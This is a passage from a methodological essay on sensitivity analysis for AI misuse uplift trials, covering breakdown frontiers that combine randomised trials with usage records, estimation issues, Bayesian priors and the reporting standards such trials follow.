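Among the people in the records, the effect is at least 64.02 − 48.15, or 15.9 points, and at most 66 − 45, or 21 points. The trial group's effect is 10 points and has a weight of 10%, so the effect for everyone lies between 15.3 and 19.9 points.

With ρ at 0.1, the records alone put the effect between 15.3 and 24.5 points. With γ at 0.1, the trial alone puts it between 0.1 and 19.9. Combining the two narrows the range to 15.3 to 19.9 points, with the lower end coming from the records and the upper end from the trial. With no limit on either violation, the effect could be anywhere from −33 to 57 points.

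### The shape of the frontier

To find where the conclusion "the model helps on average" breaks down, the researcher looks for the combinations at which the lowest possible effect reaches zero. If only the records limit the missing rates, the lowest effect in percentage points is

19.9 − 46.2ρ

which reaches zero at ρ = 0.43. If only the trial limits them, it is

10 − 99γ

which reaches zero at γ = 0.10. In between, the records set the limit on success with the model and the trial sets the limit on success without it. The lowest effect is then

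15.4 − 17.8ρ − 45γ

and the frontier slopes.

| ρ | Largest γ at which the model must still help |
|---|---|
| Below 0.43 | Any |
| Just above 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 0.61 and above | 0.10 |

Here either assumption can support the conclusion without the other, so the conclusion fails only when both violations are large enough. It holds if the records can be trusted to within 43%, however unusual the volunteers were, or if the trial can be trusted to within 10%, whatever people's reasons for choosing the model. In Masten and Poirier's frontier for the share who benefit, the conclusion needed both assumptions, so relaxing them together was worse than relaxing either alone.

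The same bounds apply to a claim that uplift is small, which a developer would usually want to establish. The claim that the model adds less than 25 points holds for any γ if ρ is below 0.11, and for any ρ if γ is below 0.15. In this example, the records support a claim of safety less strongly than the trial does, because users and non-users differ by 21 points, while the trial's arms differ by only 10.

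The frontier also depends on g, the volunteers' share of everyone in the trial and the records combined. If that share were half instead of a tenth, with the same success rates everywhere, the limits for "the model helps" would rise from 0.43 to 0.60 for ρ and from 0.10 to 0.18 for γ, only because the average would include more volunteers, whose effect is not in doubt. For misuse, the decision is not about the volunteers, so it makes more sense to set g to zero, which gives limits of 0.41 for ρ and 0.09 for γ.

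### Where the two sources conflict

If γ and ρ are both zero, the records imply that 66% of the people in them would succeed with the model, but the trial implies 60%. At small values of γ and ρ, the ranges implied by the two sources still don't meet. They meet in both arms only once γ reaches 0.10 with ρ at zero, or ρ reaches 0.30 with γ at zero. Every combination below the line between those two points is incompatible with the data.

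The data therefore exclude the corner of the plot where both assumptions nearly hold, so a researcher who claims that both violations are tiny has to explain the mismatch some other way.

Just outside the excluded corner, the bounds are misleadingly narrow. With ρ at 0.1, lowering γ from 0.10 to 0.07 shrinks the range for the effect from 4.6 points to 1.6. The range shrinks because the assumptions have become so strict that few effects satisfy them all, not because the researcher has learned anything about the model. If γ falls slightly further, no effect satisfies them all. A very short interval on such a plot may therefore mean that the assumptions are close to contradicting each other.

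Dimitriou and colleagues note that their model cannot be used to separate confounding from differences between the two groups of people, and suggest that a component like the one in this framework could be. This component separates them only by giving each its own parameter, and the researcher still has to choose both values.

### Estimating the bounds from a sample

The example treats the success rates as known, but in practice a researcher has to estimate them for people with many different traits, along with each person's chance of choosing the model and of being in the trial. Lanners and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* describes such methods as combining a model of the outcome with weights based on each person's chance of treatment, which protects the result if one of the two is wrong.

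Lanners and colleagues derive an influence function, which measures how much each person's data raises or lowers the estimated bound. The average of these values corrects for errors in the fitted models, and their spread gives the standard error.

The protection may be less complete than the name suggests. *Vector incremental treatment effects* (Agniel, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity whose definition includes the chances of treatment. Its estimator goes wrong if the model of those chances is wrong, however good the outcome model is. The range from the records also contains a chance of treatment, e(a), so similar caution seems sensible here.

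Taking the larger or smaller of two numbers makes the bounds harder to estimate. If the two lower ends for success with the model are almost equal, a slightly different sample would change which of them counts, and the usual formulas for standard errors do not allow for this. The larger of two noisy lower ends also tends to be too high, which makes the bounds too narrow.

Lanners and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a Boltzmann operator, a weighted average that puts nearly all the weight on the larger number. In the example, the two lower ends for success with the model are 54% and 64.02%. At a moderately strong setting (k = 50, where each number x has a weight proportional to e^(kx)), the operator gives 63.95%. An average can't exceed the larger number, so the smoothing slightly lowers the lower bound. The matching version for the minimum raises the upper bound, so before sampling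 error the smoothed range is always at least as wide as the exact one.

Other smoothing formulas err in the opposite direction. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses one called log-sum-exp for a related problem. The basic form of log-sum-exp gives a number slightly above the true maximum. The paper also analyzes a direct estimator with no smoothing, which requires a condition on how often the competing limits are nearly equal.

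### Four regions

Lanners and colleagues calculate the bounds over a grid of values for γ and ρ and sort each combination into one of four regions.

| Region | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Conclusive | The whole range is on one side of zero, even after an allowance for sampling error |
| Tentative | The estimated range is on one side of zero, but sampling error could change that |
| Inconclusive | The estimated range includes zero |
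| Incompatible | The two sources differ by more than this combination allows |

The line between tentative and inconclusive is the estimated frontier from the worked example. The line between conclusive and tentative depends on the amount of data. Suppose the example comes from a trial of 200 people, half in each arm, and records on 1,800. By an ordinary approximation, the lowest effect based on the records alone stays clearly above zero until ρ is about 0.32. The lowest effect based on the trial alone is never clearly above zero, because the 95% interval around the trial's 10-point difference runs from about −4 to 24 points. The conclusive part of this plot therefore depends entirely on the records, and randomisation, the trial's main advantage, contributes almost nothing to it.

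With ten times as many people in both sources, the records would support the conclusion for ρ below about 0.39, and the trial would support it for any ρ when γ is below about 0.06.

Sampling error affects the incompatible region too. In the smaller version, the success rates with the model differ by 6 points between the trial and the records. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large, so the gap doesn't justify ruling out γ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05.

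### Small classes in Tennessee

Lanners and colleagues apply the method to Project STAR, an experiment on class size. According to the systematic review *Small class sizes for improving student achievement in primary and secondary schools*, the experiment ran in Tennessee from 1985 to 1989 and followed children from kindergarten to third grade. It compared small classes with regular ones and also tested teachers' aides in regular classes.

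The outcome is performance on a standardised test in third grade. Lanners and colleagues find that the results are robust to violations of both assumptions at once, on average and in the subgroups they examine, including children who entered kindergarten before age six and those who entered at six or older.

That finding concerns only the direction of the effect, not whether the gain is large enough to justify the cost of smaller classes.

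Another analysis of the same experiment shows how much the results depend on the method. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) reanalyses Project STAR, which it says randomised more than 7,000 students across 79 schools. It replaced the randomised comparison group with a constructed non-experimental one and used a single parameter, Γ, to limit hidden differences between the groups. As Γ grew, the estimated effect of small classes quickly became negative. The paper suggests that its method may be too conservative for small samples, since it made a separate estimate for each school.

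Both analyses can be correct. One could still use a randomised comparison when the records became doubtful, but the other had discarded it. Their parameters also measure different things, so a large Γ is not comparable with a large γ or ρ.

Class size is also easier to study than misuse, because schools give the same test to children in small and regular classes and know which class each child is in.

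### A test with persistent attackers

We can check the bounds against the earlier example of persistent attackers, where we know the true effect among attackers was 10 points. Persistent people were 30% of the volunteers and 60% of the attackers, and they succeeded about four times as often as others in both arms. From the success rates in that example, we can calculate how large the violations were and the bounds at those values. Here g is zero, so the bounds describe attackers only.

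| | Persistent people favour the model | Persistent people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the trial | 7 points | 7 points |
| Difference in the records | 13 points | 7 points |
| Smallest γ that covers the truth | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Smallest ρ that covers the truth | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Bounds at those values | 9.1 to 12.4 points | 5.6 to 10.3 points |

When persistent people favour the model, the bounds contain the true effect of 10 points and exclude both wrong estimates. When persistent people avoid the model, both sources give an effect of 7 points, but the plot would show that they conflict. Non-users in the records succeed 6.5% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the trial's control arm, so with ρ at zero the sources conflict unless γ is at least 0.71. With the violations set to their true values, the upper bound is 10.3 points, so a developer also could not conclude that the model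 adds less than 10 points.

These results depend on γ and ρ, whose values nobody would know. If the researcher had set both to 0.2, the sources would have been incompatible in either version, which at least shows that larger violations are needed to reconcile them.

### One cause, two parameters

The plot treats γ and ρ as if they could vary independently, but a single hidden trait can drive both. We keep the version in which persistent people favour the model, and assume that they succeed k times as often as others in each arm.

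| k | Smallest γ needed | Smallest ρ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

As persistence matters more to success, both violations grow, and their combined values trace a path outwards from the corner of the plot. A researcher worried about persistence could draw this path and see where it crosses the frontier. With these shares of persistent people, ρ cannot exceed 0.69, however much persistence matters. If persistence affected who joined a trial but not who used a model, γ would grow while ρ stayed at zero.

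Without the path, the frontier is still valid as a warning because it covers every combination of γ and ρ. But it may be too pessimistic if much of the region beyond it requires both γ and ρ to be large for reasons nobody can name.

The bounds are also pessimistic because they allow attackers to do better than volunteers when both have the model and worse when neither does, even though persistence raises success in both arms. With γ at 0.47 and without using the records, the trial's 7-point uplift could be anywhere from 0.1 to 13.9 points for attackers. If the same factor had to multiply the success rates in both arms, the range would be 3.7 to 10.3, which still contains the truth. But then no γ below 1 could overturn a finding that the model helps. That is a strong assumption, because it requires the risk ratio to be the same for volunteers and attackers.

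### What usage logs could supply

Real usage logs seldom record outcomes. Without outcomes, the records provide no range, and the plot reduces to a single breakdown point for γ.

That point is easy to calculate for the published trials. Take the effect among people outside the trial, and let R be the trial's risk ratio. A finding that the model helps fails when γ reaches

(R − 1) / (R + 1)

and a finding that uplift is less than M-fold fails when γ reaches

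(M − R) / (M + R)

| Finding | Risk ratio used | γ at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models help novices on computer-based biology tests | 2.4 (lower limit) | 0.41 |
| Models help novices grow cells (Active Site) | 1.25 (estimate alone) | 0.11 |
| Less than twofold uplift on the three central tasks (Active Site) | 0.79 (estimate alone) | 0.43 |
| Less than fivefold uplift on the same tasks | 2.62 (upper limit) | 0.31 |

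The rows that use the estimate alone make their findings look more robust than they are, since sampling error already undermines both. Accounting for the persistent attackers would require a γ of 0.47, which is larger than any value in the table. But that kind of persistence would not overturn any of these findings by itself, because it changes the risk ratio very little. The values in the table assume the worst case, in which attackers differ from volunteers in opposite directions in the two arms.

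A developer could do better by finding out how often a representative sample of users succeeded. Confounding cannot arise when everyone had the model, so ρ drops out, and only the rate without the model remains unknown. Return to the main example, but suppose that everyone in the records used the model and that 66% succeeded. With the trial group still 10% of the whole, the lowest effect in points is

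15.4 − 45γ

so the conclusion that the model helps survives until γ is 0.34. With the trial alone it failed at 0.10. A single follow-up survey of users would more than triple the tolerable difference between volunteers and users, without any data on non-users. (The result would describe users in general, not attackers.)

The survey would have to measure success accurately, because neither axis of the plot accounts for errors in recorded success. In the original example with non-users, suppose a tenth of the users' recorded successes were false. Their true success rate would be 59.4% instead of 66%, and the largest tolerable ρ would fall from 0.43 to 0.31. The corrected rate would also almost match the trial's 60%, so the conflict between the sources in that arm would nearly disappear.

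### When a percentage of nothing is nothing

Both γ and ρ are proportions of a success rate, so the bounds can be too narrow when success is rare. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the range from the trial runs from 0 × (1 − γ) to 0 × (1 + γ), which is zero at both ends for any γ. The method would then rule out any attacker succeeding without the model, even if γ were set high enough to allow for attackers ten times as capable as the volunteers.

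If success in Anthropic's weapon-planning trial for Claude Opus 4 means a plan without critical failures, both arms scored zero. The calculation would then give an effect of zero for attackers at every value of γ. Agniel and colleagues identify the same weakness in a related parameter, which limits the ratio between an unseen average and an observed one. Some finite limit is guaranteed to hold only if the observed averages are bounded away from zero.

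Part of the problem is sampling error. If the true success rate were 4%, a control arm of 76 people would still have no successes about 4% of the time, so a researcher could apply γ to an upper confidence limit instead of to zero. This helps account for sampling error, but attackers may have skills that no volunteer had, and no multiple of the volunteers' success rate accounts for those skills.

The limits on increases and decreases are also unequal. At γ = 1, attackers' success could fall to zero but at most double. Allowing it to triple requires γ = 2, but then the lower end is below zero, which is meaningless. Agniel and colleagues avoid this by using a ratio, so that a limit of 3 allows an average to be three times as large or a third as large.

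Results also depend on how the researcher scores the outcome. Suppose pupils in small classes average 606 on a test and others average 600. With a trial alone, the finding that small classes help pupils outside the trial fails when γ is 0.005. Subtracting 500 from every score changes the averages to 106 and 100, and the finding then fails when γ is 0.029. It looks almost six times as robust, although the pupils and the 6-point gain are the same. Agniel and colleagues point out that multiplying an outcome by a constant leaves their parameter unchanged but adding a constant changes it, so robustness values are comparable only if the lowest possible score is fixed.

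With a yes-or-no outcome there seems to be no scale to choose, but the researcher can count either successes or failures. The main example gives different answers for the two:

| | Counting successes | Counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ρ, for any γ | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Largest γ, for any ρ | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Sources conflict at ρ = 0 unless γ is at least | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sources conflict at γ = 0 unless ρ is at least | 0.30 | 0.59 |

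The frontier moves only slightly because the success rates are near 50%, but the incompatible region changes much more. The frontier moves more when success is rare. If 5% of volunteers succeed, a γ of 0.1 allows attackers a success rate between 4.5% and 5.5% when applied to successes, and between 0% and 14.5% when applied to failures.

Other parameters avoid some of these faults. Dimitriou and colleagues compare the Bayesian analysis they prefer with a method that adds a fixed amount, δ, to each average and subtracts the same amount from it. If δ is in percentage points, the method works for an arm with no successes and gives the same answer whether we count successes or failures. But when about 6% of people succeed, even a δ of 5 points is a large allowance.

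*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) limits the share of people for whom an assumption may fail, and it can relax several assumptions at once. A computer then searches for the most extreme effects that fit the data. The approach works for treatments and outcomes with few categories. One example is a voting experiment in which a few people might respond to encouragement by staying at home.

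Applied to the gap between volunteers and attackers, this parameter would set the share of attackers who may differ from the volunteers in any way, while most attackers would be assumed to behave like the volunteers. If no volunteer succeeded without the model and 5% of attackers may be different, the attackers' unaided success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. In the main example, the largest tolerable share of attackers who differ is about 10%, whether the researcher counts successes or failures.

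A share can also make a finding look much more fragile than a proportion does. On Active Site's estimate alone, the claim of less than twofold uplift on the three central tasks holds until γ reaches 0.43. But it would fail if just over 7% of attackers were people who could complete the work only with a model and the rest were exactly like the volunteers.

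## How can one judge whether a violation that large is plausible?

A breakdown frontier shows how large a violation would overturn a finding, but someone still has to judge how large the violation actually is. Active Site's trial included no attackers, so it cannot show whether 1% or 20% of attackers could complete the work only with a model.

Some violations are easy to check. The gap in cell growing would disappear only if scorers had misjudged at least 11 of Active Site's 153 participants. Rechecking 50 randomly chosen results would then miss all 11 only about 1% of the time, so finding no errors would practically rule that explanation out. Researchers can't audit how volunteers differ from attackers, or people's private reasons for choosing a model, so they have to rely on indirect evidence for those.

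### Hiding a recorded trait

Benchmarking uses a trait that researchers recorded as a stand-in for one they did not. Masten and Poirier left out age and household size from the Ugandan data to judge whether a breakdown point was large. In the invented study where students chose their own tools and the model was useless, leaving out laboratory experience makes the model appear to produce an 18-point gain. A researcher who saw that would know not to trust a 10-point finding if another trait as influential as experience might be missing.

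For carrying a trial's result to other people, *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* measures a trait's strength with two partial R² values. A partial R² is the share of the remaining variation that a trait explains, after the other recorded traits have explained what they can. One value concerns who is in the trial and who is in the target population:

partial R² of age = (R² with all traits − R² without age) / (1 − R² without age)

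If all the recorded traits together explain 30% of that variation, and the traits other than age explain 20%, the partial R² of age is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. Researchers estimate the other value, the share of the variation in the treatment's effect that age explains, from the trial. They multiply the two values and compare the product with the robustness value, the smallest product that could overturn the finding.

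In the paper's example, a product of 0.04 would reverse the sign of the effect, and age, the strongest recorded trait, has a product of 0.02. A hidden trait would therefore need twice age's product, which it would reach by exceeding age by only 41% on each of the two R² values. Bias grows with the square root of the product, so a trait exactly as strong as age would already remove 71% of the effect.

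*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) points out that this informal comparison also has a technical flaw, because its two quantities adjust for different sets of traits. Here, the figure for age adjusts for the other recorded traits, while the robustness value for a hidden trait adjusts for all of them, including age. Cinelli and Hazlett proposed a formal version in 2020 that avoids the mismatch. The researcher supposes that the hidden trait is at most k times as strong as age, after accounting for the other traits, and works out which parameter values follow. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) adapts this to trials, with one multiple for the weights that make volunteers resemble the target population and another for the treatment effect.

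Attackers may differ from volunteers in several ways at once, so a benchmark based on a single trait can be too mild. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) lets researchers hide a group of recorded traits at once and average the result over all groups of the same size.

Benchmarking against measured traits doesn't help if the hidden trait is unlike any of them. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that benchmarking cannot rule out confounding, and that it works best when researchers already have a good idea which traits matter. For example, nonverbal reasoning may be a weak benchmark in Active Site's data, because the team found no sign that it changed the models' effect. If a measured trait has almost no influence, a hidden trait could be ten times as strong and still be unremarkable.

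Training would make a better benchmark, but everyone in the trial was a novice, so the results cannot show how training changes uplift. The traits that distinguish attackers are often ones that a trial deliberately holds constant. To get a useful benchmark, researchers would have to recruit some people who are not typical novices and accept a less uniform sample.

### What a trial can confirm about the records

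If usage records included outcomes and non-users, researchers could try to measure confounding by subtraction, comparing the effect in the records with the effect in the trial. Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data*, prove a limit on what that can establish. They assume exchangeability across studies, so that the whole gap is confounding. For people with recorded traits x, the gap is

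Δ(x) = true effect at x − effect in the records at x

and they ask whether trial data can confirm that Δ(x) stays within stated limits, such as ±5 points, at every x.

A developer who wants to rely on the records needs an equivalence test, where the null hypothesis is that confounding exceeds the limits somewhere and the developer needs evidence to reject it. A falsification test has the opposite null hypothesis, so confounding is presumed to be within the limits unless there is evidence against that. Similarly, a developer who wants to claim low uplift needs a test against a margin.

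The theorem implies that no useful equivalence test exists without further assumptions. If a test declares unsound records sound at most 5% of the time, it also declares sound records sound at most 5% of the time, however large the trial. A researcher would do as well by ignoring the data and declaring the records sound at random one time in 20.

This is because confounding could affect only ages that no participant has. Suppose the records are wrong by 50 points for people whose age falls within one particular day of a 20-year range, and perfect for everyone else. A trial of 153 people spread evenly over those ages would include nobody from that day about 98% of the time, and its data would then look the same as if all the records were perfect. A test that passed perfect records 60% of the time would therefore pass these faulty ones almost as often, far exceeding a 5% error rate. The same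 argument works for a larger trial if the day is replaced with an hour.

Falsification is still possible, because a trial can detect confounding that affects enough people. Fawkes and colleagues show that data can put a lower limit on a sensitivity parameter for confounding, but the upper limit of any valid confidence interval will almost always be the largest value the parameter can take. Defending a finding requires an upper limit, so knowing that confounding is at least 0.2 on some scale does not help a researcher whose conclusion fails at 0.4.

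The theorem covers effects at every value of a trait that varies continuously, such as exact age. It does not prevent researchers from putting an upper limit on average confounding. The 50-point error in the example would move the average by less than a hundredth of a point, because it affects so few people. If the only recorded trait is whether someone has had laboratory training, there are no values between those of the participants where an error could go undetected.

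For misuse, though, a small group can be the one that matters. Attackers are presumably a tiny share of a model's users, so an error confined to them would hardly change the average for all users. The theorem also relies on exchangeability, which is a generous assumption. Without it, differences between the two groups of people could explain the whole gap, and researchers would no longer have even the lower limit.

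To get an upper limit, Fawkes and colleagues have to assume that confounding changes gradually from one kind of person to the next. They express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar heights. Data on a 29-year-old and a 31-year-old in the trial then provide evidence about a 30-year-old who is not in it. The straight-line correction described earlier rests on a stricter assumption of the same kind.

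The results are only partly encouraging, because the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect well under 95% of the time in two simulations. The rate was 79% in a simulation with 1,000 trial participants and ten traits, built to satisfy the assumption, and 83% in one based on real data about infants' health. A rival version's rate in the first simulation was only 30%.

### Putting a probability on the violation

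A decision may need a probability as well as a frontier. To apply the rule that safeguards are worth having when the chance of danger exceeds K/H, one needs an estimate of that chance. Bayesian sensitivity analysis provides one by adding a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the researcher believes about the violation before seeing the results.

A rough calculation for Active Site's main outcome shows how much the prior matters. The estimated difference was −1.4 points, with a standard error of about 4.3. The calculation assumes that the effect among attackers equals the effect among volunteers plus a bias, and that the uncertainties about the volunteer effect and the bias both follow a bell curve. A prior for the bias then gives the probability that the model adds more than 10 points for attackers.

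| Belief about the bias | Chance of more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| No bias | 0.4% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 2 points | 0.8% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 4 points | 2.6% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 8 points | 10% |
| Centred on 4, standard deviation 4 points | 10% |

A company that acts at a 1% chance would add safeguards under the last three beliefs. A regulator that acts at 50% would not ban the model under any of the beliefs, so it doesn't need to know which is right. Collecting more data of the same kind would not settle which belief is right. If the estimate stayed the same and there were no sampling error, the fourth figure would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

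Experts could supply the prior, but their forecasts for Active Site were far too high.

Dimitriou and colleagues build a prior into a complete model of a trial and observational records. For each arm, the model contains two curves. One, μₑ(x), is the average outcome in the trial for people with traits x, and the other, μₒ(x), is the average in the records. Their prior links the curves:

μₑ(x) = u₁(x)

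μₒ(x) = κ·u₁(x) + √(1 − κ²)·u₂(x)

Here u₁ and u₂ are independent random curves from the same Gaussian process, and κ is the correlation between the trial's curve and the records' curve. The paper's symbol for κ is ρ, which is unrelated to the earlier ρ. If κ is 1, the curves are identical, which means there is no confounding, and the analysis pools the two sources. If κ is 0, the records have no influence. A smaller κ therefore allows a larger violation, whereas with most sensitivity parameters a larger value does.

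If κ is below 1, the records cannot reduce the variance of the estimate below 1 − κ² times its value from the trial alone, however many records there are. This limit keeps even a million confounded records from overwhelming a small trial. A margin of ±12 points from the trial alone could shrink to ±5.2 at best if κ is 0.9, and only to ±10.4 if κ is 0.5.

One simulation combined a trial of 50 people with records on 5,000, and the true effect was 0.2. Confounding raised the pooled estimate to about 1.0. With the records alone, the finding of a positive effect failed once κ dropped to about 0.96, and adding the trial lowered that breakdown point to 0.86. But the combined interval contained the true effect only when κ was below 0.95. A researcher who trusted the records enough to choose 0.97 would have correctly found a positive effect but estimated it at more than three times its true size.

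Dimitriou and colleagues also analyse synthetic data modelled on a trial of oral semaglutide, a diabetes drug, and on US insurance claims. The drug lowered HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.73 percentage points using the trial alone and by 0.85 with full pooling. The interval excluded zero at every κ, so the finding had no breakdown point. The trial of 2,922 people was large enough to establish the finding by itself, unlike an uplift trial with nine successes.

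Almost all of the change in that example took place between κ = 1 and κ = 0.99. Someone who chose 0.95 to express strong trust in the claims data would in effect have ignored them. A sensible prior for κ would be hard to set when such small changes in it matter so much, and Dimitriou and colleagues recommend reporting the result for every κ instead of choosing one.

The answer also depends on how sharply the curves can bend and how far they can stray from their starting average, both of which the researchers have to specify. Dimitriou's team estimated these settings once and treated them as known, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about them. The formulas also require a continuous outcome, such as blood sugar, and would need reworking for most uplift trials, which record success or failure.

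### Objections to sensitivity analysis

One objection is that nobody can interpret the parameters. Few biosecurity officials have a view on whether γ is above 0.31, and there is no general rule for how large a breakdown value should be. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022), which is about how treatments produce their effects, accepts that the threshold depends on the problem and cannot be derived mathematically.

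Researchers can reduce this difficulty by choosing parameters that count people, such as the number of misjudged results or the share of attackers who could succeed only with a model. Leaving the parameter out doesn't avoid the judgement, because anyone who applies a trial's result directly to attackers has assumed, without defending it, that γ is zero.

Researchers could also choose a flattering frontier after seeing the data. As with the claim of less than twofold uplift, the same results can look robust if they measure the violation as a proportion but fragile if they measure it as a share of attackers. Registering the conclusion, axes and units before the trial would prevent this. Publishing the underlying counts as well would let sceptics draw a different frontier, which may protect better against bias because no plan anticipates every problem.

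The charge of false precision is harder to answer. Active Site's claim of less than fivefold uplift fails at a γ of 0.31. If one more person in the model arm had completed the three tasks, it would have failed at about 0.23. Since one participant can change the first decimal place, the second is meaningless. The formulas may also be wrong. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* advises against treating its bounds as exact confidence intervals, since they can be too wide or too narrow when its assumptions fail. Rounding helps, as does stating the result in words that go no further than the evidence, such as "a modest difference between attackers and volunteers would overturn this."

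Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests for uplift don't make sense, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They think a good study should describe in detail how people use a model. Observers would record the number and type of mistakes at each stage of a task, and these observations would count as much as success rates. The researchers add that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from uplift studies.

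Watching people use a model can reveal possible safeguards that comparing success rates would not. While designing the pilot, the researchers gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This suggested that having models refuse instructions for operating specific laboratory equipment could be a safeguard.

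The case against testing is weaker. Developers do face go or no-go decisions, and Anthropic has compared uplift results with stated thresholds when choosing safeguards. Random assignment also deals with variation between people better than with any other problem, since that variation makes an estimate less precise but does not bias it. A descriptive claim can also be causal. An observer who says that a model's advice made novices give up sooner needs to know how soon they would have given up without it.

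Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for sample size that has a similar weakness. They suggest that the model group should have about 1/p people, where p is the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If p is 1%, the group would have 100 people, since they reason that researchers want to see uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But the chance of giving up and the frequency of uplift are different quantities. Even if both were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one case of uplift, and a 95% chance would require about 300 people.

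Romero-Severson and colleagues direct much of their argument against yes-or-no tests, and a frontier is not one. Detailed notes on what happened in a trial would also make its frontier more useful. Notes on why people left would help readers judge how many of them might have succeeded, and notes on where participants got stuck would show which kinds of skill change a model's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues want large trials to identify where uplift happens, so that researchers can turn those moments into automated tests for each new model. These tests would be much faster than trials, but they would add the assumption that a model's test score predicts how much it helps people, which could also fail.

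### What a trial report has to disclose

Outsiders can calculate some of these bounds from a few counts. For worst-case bounds on dropout, they need four numbers from each arm: how many people were assigned to it, how many succeeded, how many left, and how many of those who left had already succeeded. For leakage, they need to know how many control participants used a model and how many of those succeeded. Percentages or odds ratios alone are not enough, and neither is an unexplained ±, like the one in the system card for Claude Opus 4.

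Two documents offer guidance on reporting. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for automated benchmarks and an appendix with preliminary advice on trials with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers only such trials and has 33 guidelines.

| Assumption or choice | What outsiders need | STREAM | The 2026 guidelines |
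|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an outcome | The four counts for each arm | Refers readers to clinical-trial guidance | Chart the flow of participants and track dropout by arm |
| Control arm has no model | Number who used one, and their results | Report precautions and notable breaches | Track actual use with logs or recordings |
| Scoring is right | Errors found on a second scoring | Agreement between graders, for benchmarks | Blind the scorers and report their agreement |
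| Model stays the same | Versions and dates | State the models and safeguards | Check sensitivity to changes during the study |
| Volunteers resemble attackers | Results broken down by recorded traits | Describe recruitment and backgrounds | Record traits before randomisation and share individual data |
| Conclusion fixed in advance | The margin and when researchers set it | State what would falsify the conclusion, and whether it was registered | Register the protocol and the smallest effect that matters |

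None of STREAM's 28 criteria mentions sensitivity analysis. The closest are requests for measures of uncertainty, results under alternative test conditions, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. The appendix also suggests discussing how breaches or an unrepresentative sample may have affected the results, but a discussion without numbers would satisfy that. STREAM's sample falsification condition lists an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices as one sign of elevated concern. It doesn't specify whether the estimate or the whole interval has to reach 30 points, or how much bias to allow for.

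Under Guideline 29 of the 2026 guidelines, researchers should run sensitivity analyses for violated assumptions, missing data, uneven compliance and changes in the AI system, report all of them, and separate planned analyses from later ones. The guideline does not mention bounds or breakdown points. Researchers could therefore comply by rerunning the analysis without the control participants who admitted using AI, as Active Site's team did, and reporting that nothing changed. They would not have to say how many undetected AI users in the control group would change the conclusion.

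Some of the strictest guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* concern sampling error. For new causal claims, they set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The matching confidence interval is about 43% wider, which makes a chance finding less likely but does not reduce bias. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following its guidelines improves research.

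Developers have good reason to withhold a misuse trial's protocols and transcripts, which could help attackers. They can still publish how many people left each arm, since those counts wouldn't help anyone make a virus. Where individual records are too sensitive to publish, STREAM's approach to hazardous details would also work. The developer gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. The institute could calculate the frontier from the full data and publish the curve without the individual records.
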